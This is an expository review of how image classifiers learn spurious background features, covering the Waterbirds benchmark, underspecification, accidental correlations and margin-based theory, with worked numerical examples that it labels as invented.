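# Spurious Background Features and Out-of-Distribution Generalisation in Small-Data Deep Learning

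## Objects, backgrounds and learning from labelled images

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cow" and "camel". Most current classifiers are neural networks. Instead of writing rules for recognising each class, engineers label pictures with the correct class and let an automatic procedure adjust the network until its answers match the labels. The trained network usually works well on new pictures that resemble the training pictures. But most pictures of cows show grass and most pictures of camels show sand, so a network that only distinguishes green pictures from beige ones also gets most of the training answers right. Such a network will misclassify a cow on a beach. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call this shortcut learning, where a shortcut is a decision rule that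 does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions.

The cow and camel example is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which reports no measurements for it. The observation behind it comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested the commercial tagging service ClarifAI on three photographs. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For a third picture, also by the sea, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". Three pictures are too few to support a general conclusion, and Beery and colleagues used them only to motivate a study of 57,868 images from wildlife cameras.

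### What training minimises

Each training example consists of a picture, represented as a grid of numbers $x$, and its label $y$. The network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, written together as $\theta$. A loss function $\ell$ measures how bad each answer is. With two classes coded as $+1$ and $-1$, a common choice is $\log(1+e^{-y f(x)})$, where $f(x)$ is the network's score for the picture. A score of 3 gives a loss of about 0.05 if the label is $+1$ and about 3.05 if it is $-1$.

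Standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training pictures:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Software approaches this minimum by gradient descent, a long series of small changes to $\theta$ that each lower the loss slightly. The formula doesn't refer to objects, so a network that identifies a cow by the grass under it has the same loss as one that identifies it by its head, if both give the same score.

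### Core features, spurious features and nuisance factors

A feature is a property that a program can compute from a picture, such as the outline of an animal or the share of green pixels. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) separates core features from spurious ones. A core feature belongs to the object itself and keeps its relation to the label when conditions change. For example, a camel has a hump whether it stands on sand or grass. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but may not do so at deployment, wherever people later use the classifier.

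A nuisance factor is anything that varies between images without changing the correct label. Besides background, Beery and colleagues list six for wildlife cameras: poor light, motion blur, animals that appear very small, bushes or rocks in the way, camouflage, and animals so close that only part of the body shows. A nuisance factor becomes a spurious feature only when the training data link it to the label. If half the cows and half the camels stood on grass, the grass would vary between images but would not help predict which animal was shown. The link may be systematic, meaning it holds across the whole population the images come from, or accidental, meaning it arose by chance because the sample is small.

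These definitions are a choice, because researchers have not agreed on one. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, identify three lines of work that define shortcuts differently. The first defines a shortcut as a feature that gives high accuracy on familiar data but fails when the data change, the second as a feature whose link with the label is not causal, and the third as a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can disrupt. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on the causal definition usual in statistics. Far more papers objected to correlations because they fail to carry over to new data (44%), are irrelevant to the task (36%), are harmful (28%) or differ from human judgement (18%), and a paper could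 give several reasons.

Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious depends more on what the developer intends than on anything in the data. This seems largely right for photographs. One of their examples is a picture labelled "tench" in ImageNet, a very large public collection of labelled photographs. It shows a person posing with a freshly caught fish. The person counts as background only because ImageNet has a class for the fish and none for the angler. Bell and Wang also point out that no correlation holds under every imaginable change, so saying that a model "generalises" means little without naming the conditions.

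The working definition above follows Arjovsky and colleagues, who call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Unlike the causal definition, it does not count a correlation as spurious just because neither variable causes the other. For example, the height of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so one reliably predicts the other without causing it. A drawback of the working definition is that whether a feature is spurious depends on where the model is deployed. Grass is a spurious feature for a phone app that is also used on beaches, but a harmless one for a camera fixed above a single pasture.

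### When the object alone settles the label

Some definitions of a spurious feature are stricter. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, study the automatic choice of optimisation programs, not images. They call a feature spurious only if, during training, it carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks, and carries none at deployment. A photograph taken at night fits this well, because the dark shape might be a cow or a camel and the ground under it helps to tell which.

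A daylight photograph does not fit. With the animal in plain view, its shape settles the label, and the grass adds nothing to what the shape already tells us:

$$P(y \mid \text{object}, \text{background}) = P(y \mid \text{object})$$

When the object alone determines the label, the background is not a spurious feature on the stricter definition, and there is no shortcut to explain. Networks still fail in such cases. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The hair determines whether the correct label is "blond", yet networks trained in the ordinary way still rely on the person's gender. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) makes the same criticism of earlier theory. Many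 explanations assumed that the object is only partly informative, so the most accurate classifier must also use the background. Those explanations do not apply when the object is sufficient.

Grass probably does give some extra information to a network that has seen too few cows to recognise their shape, even though shape alone settles the label for a person. A definition that considers only the data will miss this, because the limitation is in the network. Difficulty recognising shapes cannot be the full explanation, however, because Puli and colleagues produced the failure in a simple linear model that receives the decisive feature directly as an input.

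Li and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a shortcut through the behaviour of a particular model. A model relies on the background if it gives different answers for a cow on grass and a cow on sand, but the same answer for a cow and a camel that are both on grass. This holds regardless of what the background adds in principle. The definition covers the daylight case, but it is broad, since they prove that if a core feature exists, any model with accuracy between 0 and 100% has some shortcut in this sense.

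### Three meanings of small data

"Small data" can mean few images in all, few images per class, or few minority examples inside a large set.

Research on small-data deep learning usually measures dataset size in images per class. Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2022), in *Image Classification with Small Datasets*, put the range at tens or hundreds. Few-shot learning uses only one or five, but the network first learns from a rich set of other classes. No threshold is absolute, and *On the Effectiveness of Neural Ensembles for Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2021) notes that what counts as "small" depends on the difficulty of the task, since easy classes may need only a few examples each.

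A dataset with few images per class can still be large if it has many classes. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 50 images per class make 50,000 in total, which *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021) describes as a rather large training set. The paper's benchmark uses 80 images per class for its medical dataset, because that dataset has few classes and would otherwise be much smaller than the others.

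The third meaning concerns the mix of training images. Majority examples are images whose background, or other spurious feature, follows the usual pattern for their class, and minority examples break that pattern. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) sorted CelebA by hair colour and gender. Of the 162,770 training portraits, 1,387 (under 1%) showed blond men. CelebA is large, but few of its pictures contradict the link between blond hair and women, and collecting twice as many portraits in the same way would not change their share.

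Counts of training images can also mislead because many networks are pretrained. Engineers first train the network on a large collection, often ImageNet, and then fine-tune it, which means they continue training from the resulting parameters on the much smaller set for the task at hand. The network already responds to fur, feathers, foliage and water when fine-tuning begins, so it usually needs fewer labelled pictures to reach good accuracy. Brigato and colleagues leave pretraining out of their definition of small-data learning, partly because it transfers poorly to unusual inputs such as satellite images with many colour bands. A pretrained network may also still depend on backgrounds, because some objects in the large collection tend to appear in particular surroundings. Bell and Wang, for example, cite a finding that flowers often accompany the insects in ImageNet.

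### Two ways for the test data to differ

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Test data from the changed source are out-of-distribution. Two kinds of shift matter for backgrounds. In a correlation shift, familiar backgrounds lose or reverse their link with the class, as when the cows appear on sand and the camels on grass. In a diversity shift, the backgrounds are new, as when both animals appear in snow that was absent from the training images. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) use these terms in *OoD-Bench*, and *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still makes the same distinction.

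Ye and colleagues also give each a formula. Let $z$ be a feature that does not determine the label, here the background, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities in the training and test data. Let $\mathcal{S}$ contain the backgrounds that occur in only one of the two, and $\mathcal{T}$ those that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y} |p(y \mid z)-q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

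Correlation shift and diversity shift both range from 0 to 1. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and in the training images 95% of cows stand on grass and 5% on sand, with the proportions reversed for camels. If half of each stand on grass and half on sand in the test images, the two backgrounds remain equally common, so the diversity shift is 0. But the chance that a grassy image shows a cow drops from 0.95 to 0.5, which gives a correlation shift of 0.45. If only 5% of cows stand on grass and 5% of camels on sand in the test images, the correlation shift rises to 0.9. If every test image shows snow instead, the diversity shift is 1 and the correlation shift is 0.

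Most of the test collections that Ye and colleagues measured show mainly correlation shift or mainly diversity shift, and most training methods meant to improve on ERM beat it on at most one of the two. After a correlation shift, a network that relies on grass is misled because grass now appears with the wrong class. If the animal is instead photographed in snow, which is a diversity shift, the grass is missing and training has not determined how the network should respond. A drop in accuracy at a new place is weaker evidence of background reliance than a drop after a correlation shift, since new light or a new camera angle could hurt even a network that uses only the animal's features.

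### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds data set for their 2019 work to study, under controlled conditions, what happens when the link between class and background breaks. They started from CUB, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and an exact outline of every bird. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of landscape and interior photographs. The water backgrounds were oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds were bamboo and broadleaf forests. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, were labelled "waterbird", and all other species "landbird". In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

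*Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists 4,795 images for training, 1,199 for validation (choosing settings) and 5,794 for testing. *ExMap* (2024) divides the training images into 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The background therefore matches the bird type in 4,555 of the 4,795 images. With 200 species as classes, CUB has about 30 training images per class. Merging the species into two classes gives each more than a thousand, and the shortage is then in the two mismatched groups, waterbirds on land (56) and landbirds on water (184).

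Landbirds make up 77% of the Waterbirds training images, so a waterbird on land belongs to the rarer class as well as having an unusual background. Errors on these images may therefore partly reflect a general bias towards predicting "landbird". *AIM* (2025) lists both the usual dataset and a harsher version in which every training image shows a bird on its usual background, so the background predicts the label as perfectly as the bird does.

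Average accuracy is a poor measure here. A classifier that looked only at the background would get 95% of the training images right and every minority example wrong. Sagawa and colleagues therefore compute accuracy separately for each combination of class and background and report the lowest of the four, the worst-group accuracy. The following numbers are invented, with a mix close to that of the training set:

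| Group | Test images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Landbirds on land | 730 | 723 | 99% |
| Landbirds on water | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Waterbirds on land | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Waterbirds on water | 220 | 211 | 96% |
| All | 1,000 | 970 | 97% |

The average accuracy is 97%, and the worst-group accuracy is 40%. With only ten waterbirds on land, a single image changes the worst-group accuracy by ten percentage points. For this reason, Sagawa and colleagues placed half of each class on land and half on water in the real validation and test sets. They weight the four groups by their shares of the training set when reporting an average, so it reflects accuracy when backgrounds match bird types as often as they do in training. Their pretrained network, fine-tuned with ERM, reached 97.3% on that average and 60.0% on its worst group.

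## Why a few images cannot separate the object from its background

Without its 240 mismatched images, the Waterbirds training set would provide no reason to classify by the bird rather than the background. Small training sets often lack such images by chance. Any learner without prior knowledge of birds would then have no evidence for favouring the bird, so the difficulty does not depend on any property of neural networks.

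### Two rules that fit the same pictures

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) point out in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that if every cow in a training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier that sorts by animal and one that sorts by background would both reach perfect accuracy on that set. A single labelled image of a cow in the desert would show which classifier is right.

A toy model shows exactly what such data leave open. Let $o$ be $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, let $b$ be $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand, and let the label be $y=o$. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of the two:

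$$f = w_o\,o + w_b\,b$$

On a majority image, $o$ and $b$ both equal $y$, so $yf = w_o + w_b$ and the loss $\log(1+e^{-yf})$ depends only on the sum of the weights. The pairs $(w_o, w_b) = (3,0)$, $(1,2)$ and $(0,3)$ all give a loss of about 0.05 on every training image. On a cow on sand, $yf = w_o - w_b$, which is 3, $-1$ and $-3$ for the three pairs, so only the first classifier labels the cow correctly. A minority image in the training set adds a loss term that depends on this difference, so the three classifiers no longer have the same loss.

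Engineers usually test a classifier on held-out images, which they set aside from the same collection before training. If the collection contains no minority examples, this test can't distinguish the three classifiers, because the held-out images contain none either and all three score 100%.

Lee and colleagues tried this with real networks by deleting every minority image from the Waterbirds training set. Two ordinary networks with averaged answers then had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Their own method trains a network with two outputs that must both fit the training labels but disagree as much as possible on unlabelled images that include the unusual pairings. It then uses 16 labels to decide which output to keep. This raised worst-group accuracy to 82.4%. The methods aren't directly comparable, because the second had extra information, but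 the result suggests that the network could learn the bird rule and that the labelled images had given it no reason to choose that rule.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. One of their examples is an epidemic model. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, so $\beta = 0.3$ per day with $D = 10$ days fits them as well as $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 5$. In their simulation, two models that fitted the early counts identically predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

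Underspecification differs from structural failure, in which the most accurate model for the training source has to use the spurious feature. For example, doctors sometimes draw in ink around skin lesions that they judge cancerous, and their judgement may rest on information that the photograph lacks. The best classifier for those photographs would therefore use the ink. The cow in daylight is a case of underspecification, because a model could be equally accurate without the shortcut.

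D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet to see how much ordinary training leaves undetermined. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions, two copies disagreed on an average of 51% of the images, compared with about 25% for the same classes in ImageNet. Ten classifiers of retinal photographs that differed only in their random starting points for fine-tuning also varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set.

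The spread between copies is good evidence of underspecification and probably underestimates it, since changing the seed produces only a few of the possible models. But the spread is small next to the fall of more than 50 points that all the copies shared. Some of that fall occurred because pixelation destroys detail. Missing evidence explains why training could have ended with a different model, but explaining why so many runs failed together requires some shared tendency in how networks learn.

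### Systematic correlations and missing exceptions

A training set can lack counterexamples because exceptions are rare or because the sample happened to line up. The rare exceptions belong to systematic correlations, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) divides by origin. Some come from the world, as waterbirds really do spend more time near water. Others come from how people collected the data, for example if photographers' signatures appear only on the waterbird pictures. Both are systematic in the sense used here. (The survey also uses the word "accidental", but for correlations that nobody put in on purpose. It leaves chance errors from small samples aside.)

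Suppose that 95% of images follow the usual pattern and that each training image is an independent draw. The chance that $N$ images contain no minority example is

$$P(\text{no minority example}) = 0.95^{N}$$

The chance that a training set contains no exception is about 60% with ten images, 36% with twenty, and 0.6% with a hundred. So most ten-image sets provide no way to distinguish the object rule from the background rule, while nearly every hundred-image set contains at least one exception.

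A small training set may lack one kind of exception to the background rule. Only 56 of the Waterbirds training images show a waterbird on land, so a random sample of 100 training images would include none of them about 31% of the time. A sample that size contains only five exceptions of any kind on average, and the background rule classifies the other 95 images correctly. A large network can fit those five individually and keep using the background for the rest.

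### Accidental correlations and coin flips

Now take a nuisance factor that has nothing to do with the class, such as whether the light comes from the left. Assume that it holds for half of all images, like a fair coin. With $n$ images of each of two classes, the factor separates the classes perfectly if all $n$ images of one class have it and all $n$ of the other lack it. There are two ways round for this to happen, each with probability $2^{-2n}$, so

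$$P(\text{perfect split}) = 2 \cdot 2^{-2n} = 2^{1-2n}$$

| Images per class | Chance for one factor | Perfect splits expected among 1,000 factors |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1/2 | 500 |
| 5 | 1/512 | about 2 |
| 10 | about 1/524,000 | about 0.002 |

Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, calculate that all $n$ images of one class share the same value of the factor with probability $2^{1-n}$. An image of the other class with that value would refute the apparent rule, so the formula above also requires $n$ images of the other class to have the opposite value.

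This is illustrative arithmetic. The figure of 1,000 factors is invented, and real images break most of the assumptions:

- Factors go together. Bright light, blue sky and an outdoor setting tend to occur in the same pictures. This leaves the expected number of perfect splits unchanged but bunches them, so that more training sets have none and some have many.
- Images are not independent draws. Five photographs of one dog in one garden are closer to a single draw than to five, which makes coincidences likelier than the table suggests.
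- Cues needn't be perfect to be tempting. At ten images per class, two or three of the 1,000 factors should still agree with the label, or with its opposite, in at least 17 of the 20 images.
- Networks can combine factors, and combinations offer many more chances of a match.

Combining variables has a large effect even in simple data. Fan, Han and Liu (2013), in *Challenges of Big Data Analysis*, repeatedly simulated 60 samples of 800 or 6,400 mutually independent variables. The strongest correlation between the first variable and any other grew with the number of variables. With 6,400, the best combination of four irrelevant variables was practically indistinguishable from the first variable. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) derives the distribution of such maximum correlations, so that researchers can check whether a finding is stronger than chance alone would produce.

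More data removes accidental correlations but not systematic ones. A factor that varies like a fair coin flip, independently of the label, typically agrees with the label in 50% of images, give or take about 16 percentage points with ten images, 5 points with a hundred and half a point with 10,000. A systematic factor that agrees with the label 95% of the time will stay close to 95% as more images are added.

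This matters when researchers use dataset size as a proxy for missing evidence. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a prostate cancer study, treats smaller training sets as more underspecified and compares 18 sizes from 100 to 8,000 cases. Size is a reasonable proxy when a feature matches the label by coincidence or when exceptions are rare. It fails if the source contains no exceptions, because the same two rules then fit 8,000 cases as well as they fit 100.

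### Cues that occur in only a few images

Rare features don't fit the coin-flip calculation. A copyright tag that appears on 1% of photographs will almost never split two classes perfectly, but it may appear on a few images of one class and none of the other. The chance that a hundred images of the other class all lack the tag is 37%. Hackstein and Bender use copyright tags as their example of a cue that may be hard to rule out by adding images from the other class.

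*Stolen Memories* (2019) describes a natural case. One training photograph of Tony Blair had a distinctive pink background. The network identified Blair mostly by his face in three test photographs, but it used the pink background in the training photograph.

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri created such coincidences deliberately in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022). They used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), which have 50,000 or 60,000 training images each. They chose a target class and added a fixed pattern to 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 100 or more of its training images. Some patterns were small, such as a square in a corner, and others were random noise across the whole picture. After training, they added the same pattern to test images and measured the fraction for which the network's probability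 for the target class rose by more than 0.1. They called this fraction the spurious score and averaged it over five networks.

For the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly between zero and three altered images on all three datasets and for both target classes tested. Small patterns generally had weaker effects. Accuracy on unaltered test images hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. Accuracy on test images carrying the pattern began to drop further at around 10 to 100 altered images. One to three altered images are therefore enough to shift the network's probabilities detectably, but more are needed to cause widespread errors.

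An artificial pattern may be easier to learn than a real background, so Yang and colleagues ran a more natural test with NICO++, a collection of images labelled with both the object and its context, such as autumn or water. They removed one context from the training data, then put back a few images of it, all from one class. In five of nine trials, ten such images (less than 0.02% of the training set) significantly increased how often the network assigned other objects in that context to that class.

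Tens of thousands of normal images don't outweigh three altered ones because none of the normal images contains the pattern, so none contradicts the link. In a simplified linear model, Yang and colleagues found that the effect jumps as soon as the share of altered images rises above zero, provided the pattern stands out from the ordinary variation around it. An accidental correlation weakens as more images show the feature with a different label, and total dataset size is a poor guide to how many do. If a feature occurs once in 50,000 photographs, it takes tens of thousands more before even one counterexample is likely, and those new photographs will also contain new one-off features.

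A network can memorise a feature that appears in only one training image. *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks* (2022) reports this on the same three datasets, even before the networks began to overfit on average. *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (2022) tested 100 randomly chosen images and found that memorisation was not guaranteed. The evidence on remedies conflicts. Yang and colleagues reduced the spurious score, though not to zero, by adding noise to the inputs or penalising large weights. Both methods are forms of regularisation, but *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks* found that regularisation made memorisation more likely.

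### The theory of memorised and correlated backgrounds

Bombari and Mondelli (2023), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, explain why accidental links should fade as data accumulate. They study models that fit every training label exactly, with backgrounds unrelated to the label. Take one training image with object $o_1$, background $b_1$ and label $y_1$. Let $f$ be the model trained on all the images and $f_{-1}$ the same model trained without this one. Now show the model the old background with an unrelated object $\tilde{o}$. To a close approximation,

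$$f(\tilde{o}, b_1) = f_{-1}(\tilde{o}, b_1) + \gamma\,\bigl(y_1 - f_{-1}(o_1, b_1)\bigr)$$

The first term cannot reflect the label $y_1$, because that model was trained without the image. The bracket is the correction needed to fit the image, and $\gamma$, which is between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that correction that carries over to any image with the same background. Suppose the label is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.3. If training on the other images already leads to a score of 0.9, only 0.03 carries over, compared with 0.24 if the score is 0.2.

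A model trained on few images predicts new ones badly, so it needs large corrections to fit them and memorises more of each background. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the fraction $\gamma$ stays above zero in two standard simplified models of neural networks, and that it tends to grow with the background's share of the image. They also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images surrounded by random noise, then tested the networks on the noise alone. Networks trained on more images classified normal test images more accurately and recovered the right label from the noise less often.

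For systematic correlations the theory is less encouraging. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, again swap the object and keep the background, and measure how far the output still follows the original label:

$$C = \mathrm{Cov}\bigl(f(\tilde{o}, b),\, y\bigr)$$

They start with plain linear regression, where the label depends only on the object, and the background is correlated with the object but not perfectly. Given enough images, the ones that break this correlation let the regression separate the object's effect from the background's. $C$ is then zero on average, because the fitted weights equal the true weights plus random error, and the true weight on the background is zero.

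The result changes when training includes a penalty on large weights, a common way to improve accuracy on new images. In the toy model above, the squares of the weights $(3,0)$ sum to 9, while those of $(1.5,1.5)$ sum to 4.5 and give the same score on majority images. The penalty therefore favours using the background as well as the object. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data and under some conditions on the features, the penalty that gives the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where $C$ is positive and still rising as the penalty grows.

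They also show that a simplified network with many more parameters than training images behaves as if it had such a penalty, even without an explicit one. This implicit penalty shrinks as the number of images grows relative to the size of the input, so more data can weaken reliance on the background even if the background remains correlated with the label. In their experiments with coloured digits and with CIFAR-10 boats and trucks, a small neural network kept using the spurious feature even with almost no explicit penalty. Using the blue background lowers the test loss as long as boats in the test images also tend to have blue backgrounds.

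## Why fitting a skewed training set rewards use of the background

ERM did badly on the worst group in Waterbirds even though the training set included 240 images of birds on mismatched backgrounds. A few exceptions, such as cows on sand, rule out a classifier that looks only at the background, but a classifier can still rely on the background for most images and fit the exceptions as special cases. Nagarajan and colleagues give two reasons why standard training produces such classifiers even when the object determines every label. A model can fit special cases with small weights, and gradient descent learns the correlation between background and label in its first steps but takes a very long time to unlearn it.

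### Margin, norm and the four-point puzzle

In the toy model above, the score is $f = w_o\,o + w_b\,b$, with $o$ for the animal and $b$ for the ground, each $+1$ or $-1$. The margin of an image is $yf$, the score with the label's sign folded in. It is positive if the answer is right. Multiplying both weights by ten multiplies every margin by ten without changing a single answer, so a margin means little until we know the size of the weights. The usual measure of that size is the norm:

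$$\|w\| = \sqrt{w_o^2 + w_b^2}$$

The max-margin classifier is the linear classifier with the smallest weight norm that gives every training image a margin of at least 1. If some linear classifier gets all the training images right, gradient descent on the usual losses converges to the max-margin classifier (up to scale) given unlimited time, even without a penalty on large weights.

There are four combinations of animal and ground. With the label's sign folded in, both majority combinations lie at $(1, 1)$ and both minority combinations at $(1, -1)$, written as (object, background). The max-margin classifier must therefore satisfy

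$$w_o + w_b \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad w_o - w_b \ge 1$$

Adding the two conditions gives $w_o \ge 1$, so the solution with the smallest norm is $(1, 0)$, which ignores the background. The share of exceptions makes no difference as long as there is at least one, because the conditions are the same however many images there are of each kind.

Real max-margin classifiers behave differently, which is puzzling because the four points seem to contain everything that matters about cows and camels. Nagarajan and colleagues split the MNIST digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and converted each image into 50,000 fixed random features so that a linear classifier could separate the classes. They then added a feature with two possible values to represent the background colour. In the test images, this feature always matched the wrong class. The more often it had matched the correct class in training,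 the lower the max-margin classifier's test accuracy was. Results were similar for two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Why exceptions are cheap to fit

In the four-point toy model, every cow has the same object value, whereas real training images range from easy to hard. Nagarajan and colleagues measured the norm that a classifier needs to fit a training set using the object alone, and found that it grows with the number of images on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They guess, but don't prove, that this happens because larger samples contain rarer and harder images.

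A classifier that uses only the object needs a much larger norm to fit the whole training set than to fit just the minority examples, because there are few of them. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap a geometric skew. Because of it, a classifier can fit the training set with a smaller norm by also using the background. Some weight on the background fits the majority examples, and the object then needs only enough weight to get the minority right despite their misleading backgrounds.

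A small example shows the effect. Suppose the hardest majority images lie at $(1, 1)$ and the hardest minority images at $(3, -1)$. The objects in the minority images are easier, but only because a handful of images is less likely to include a really difficult one. The conditions are now

$$w_o + w_b \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 3w_o - w_b \ge 1$$

The weights $(1, 0)$, which use only the object, still satisfy both conditions, with a norm of 1. The weights $(0.5, 0.5)$ also satisfy both, each with a margin of exactly 1, and their norm is only 0.71. No solution has a smaller norm, because the first condition alone requires a norm of at least 0.71.

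A hard majority object moved to the other background is at $(1, -1)$. Its score is $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, so the classifier can't tell whether it is a cow or a camel. If the hardest minority images had also been at $(1, -1)$, training would have returned the weights $(1, 0)$, and the same object would have had a margin of 1. Both versions of the training set contain exceptions to the background pattern, and the object fully determines the label in each.

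### How much weight the background receives

The same reasoning bounds the background's weight in less tidy data. Let $M$ be the norm needed to give every training image a margin of at least 1 using the object alone, and let $m$ be the norm needed to do so for the minority examples only. The background feature is again $+1$ or $-1$.

A classifier can have a background weight of 1 and object weights twice as large as those that fit the minority. Majority images then get a margin of 1 from the background, and more from the object if the object weights classify them correctly. Minority images get 2 from the object and lose 1 to the background, which leaves a margin of 1. So this classifier fits all the training images, and its norm is $\sqrt{1 + 4m^2}$. With the invented values $M = 100$ and $m = 4$, that is about 8.1, compared with 100 for using the object alone.

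The max-margin classifier has the smallest norm of all, so its norm is at most 8.1. If its background weight $w_b$ is below 1, the object must contribute at least the remaining $1 - w_b$ on every image, which requires a norm of at least $(1 - w_b) \times 100$. Both bounds can hold only if $w_b$ is at least 0.92.

The background weight also has an upper limit. A positive $w_b$ reduces the margin on the minority images, so the object must contribute a margin of $1 + w_b$ on them, which requires a norm of at least $(1 + w_b)\,m$. Since a norm of $M$ is always enough to fit the data without the background, $w_b$ can't exceed $M/m - 1$.

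With $r = m/M$, the informal version of the theorem by Nagarajan and colleagues reads

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_b \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

| $r$ | Lower bound | Upper bound | Consequence for an image with margin 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.04 | 0.60 | 24 | Switching the background lowers the margin to −0.2 or less |
| 0.9 | −0.90 | 0.11 | Switching the background leaves a margin of at least 0.78 |

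Switching the background changes the score by twice the background weight, which gives the last column. This misclassifies the image in the first row but not in the second. Between these extremes, the theorem's bounds are loose. In the example with the points $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, $r$ is 1/3 and the bounds are −0.15 and 2, a wide range around the true value of 0.5. The argument with the invented norms gives a tighter lower limit than the published one, roughly $1 - 2r$ when the norms are large, but Nagarajan and colleagues say they deliberately kept the result simple.

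The theorem relates the weight on the background to the strength of the correlation. As exceptions become rarer, $m$ shrinks relative to $M$, $r$ approaches 0, and the background weight must approach 1 or exceed it. When exceptions are as common as typical images, $r$ is close to 1 and the background weight must be close to 0. Collecting more images in the same proportions increases both norms. If norms grew as a fixed power of the number of images, $r$ would depend only on the minority's share, so a larger collection would not change it, but nobody has shown that norms grow in exactly this way.

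### Geometric skew in real data

The clearest numbers come from a table of personal records rather than images. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict a person's obesity level from features such as height, weight and habits. In the original data, public transport use was almost unrelated to the label, and the max-margin classifier gave that feature 0.008 of its total norm and got every test record right. The researchers then drew a biased training set in which public transport use matched the label in 581 records and didn't in 10. Trained on this set, the classifier gave the feature 0.12 of its total norm, and its accuracy was 99.5% on test records where the feature matched the label and 57.2% where it didn't.

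For neural networks the argument is less exact, because the margin has no agreed definition. Nagarajan and colleagues replaced the norm with the distance between the parameters and their starting values, which also tended to grow with the size of the training set. In one experiment, they drew coloured lines across CIFAR-10 images, using a different colour pattern for each of the ten classes. Half of the training images carried their own class's pattern, and the rest carried another class's pattern. A ResNet's accuracy fell by 10 points or more when the patterns no longer matched the classes.

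In a second experiment, the nuisance factor had no visible link to the class. 18,000 photographs of cats and dogs were tinted, nearly all of them bluish and about 20 greenish, regardless of the animal. On greenish test photographs, a ResNet's accuracy dropped by 20 points or more. The proposed explanation is that subtracting the green channel from the blue channel gives a nearly full-strength copy of the picture in bluish images and a negative of that copy in greenish ones. A rule that recognises cats from this difference works on almost every training image but gives the reverse answer on the greenish ones. The training data therefore did contain a spurious feature, but a person looking for a link between colour and animal would have missed it. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training images were greenish.

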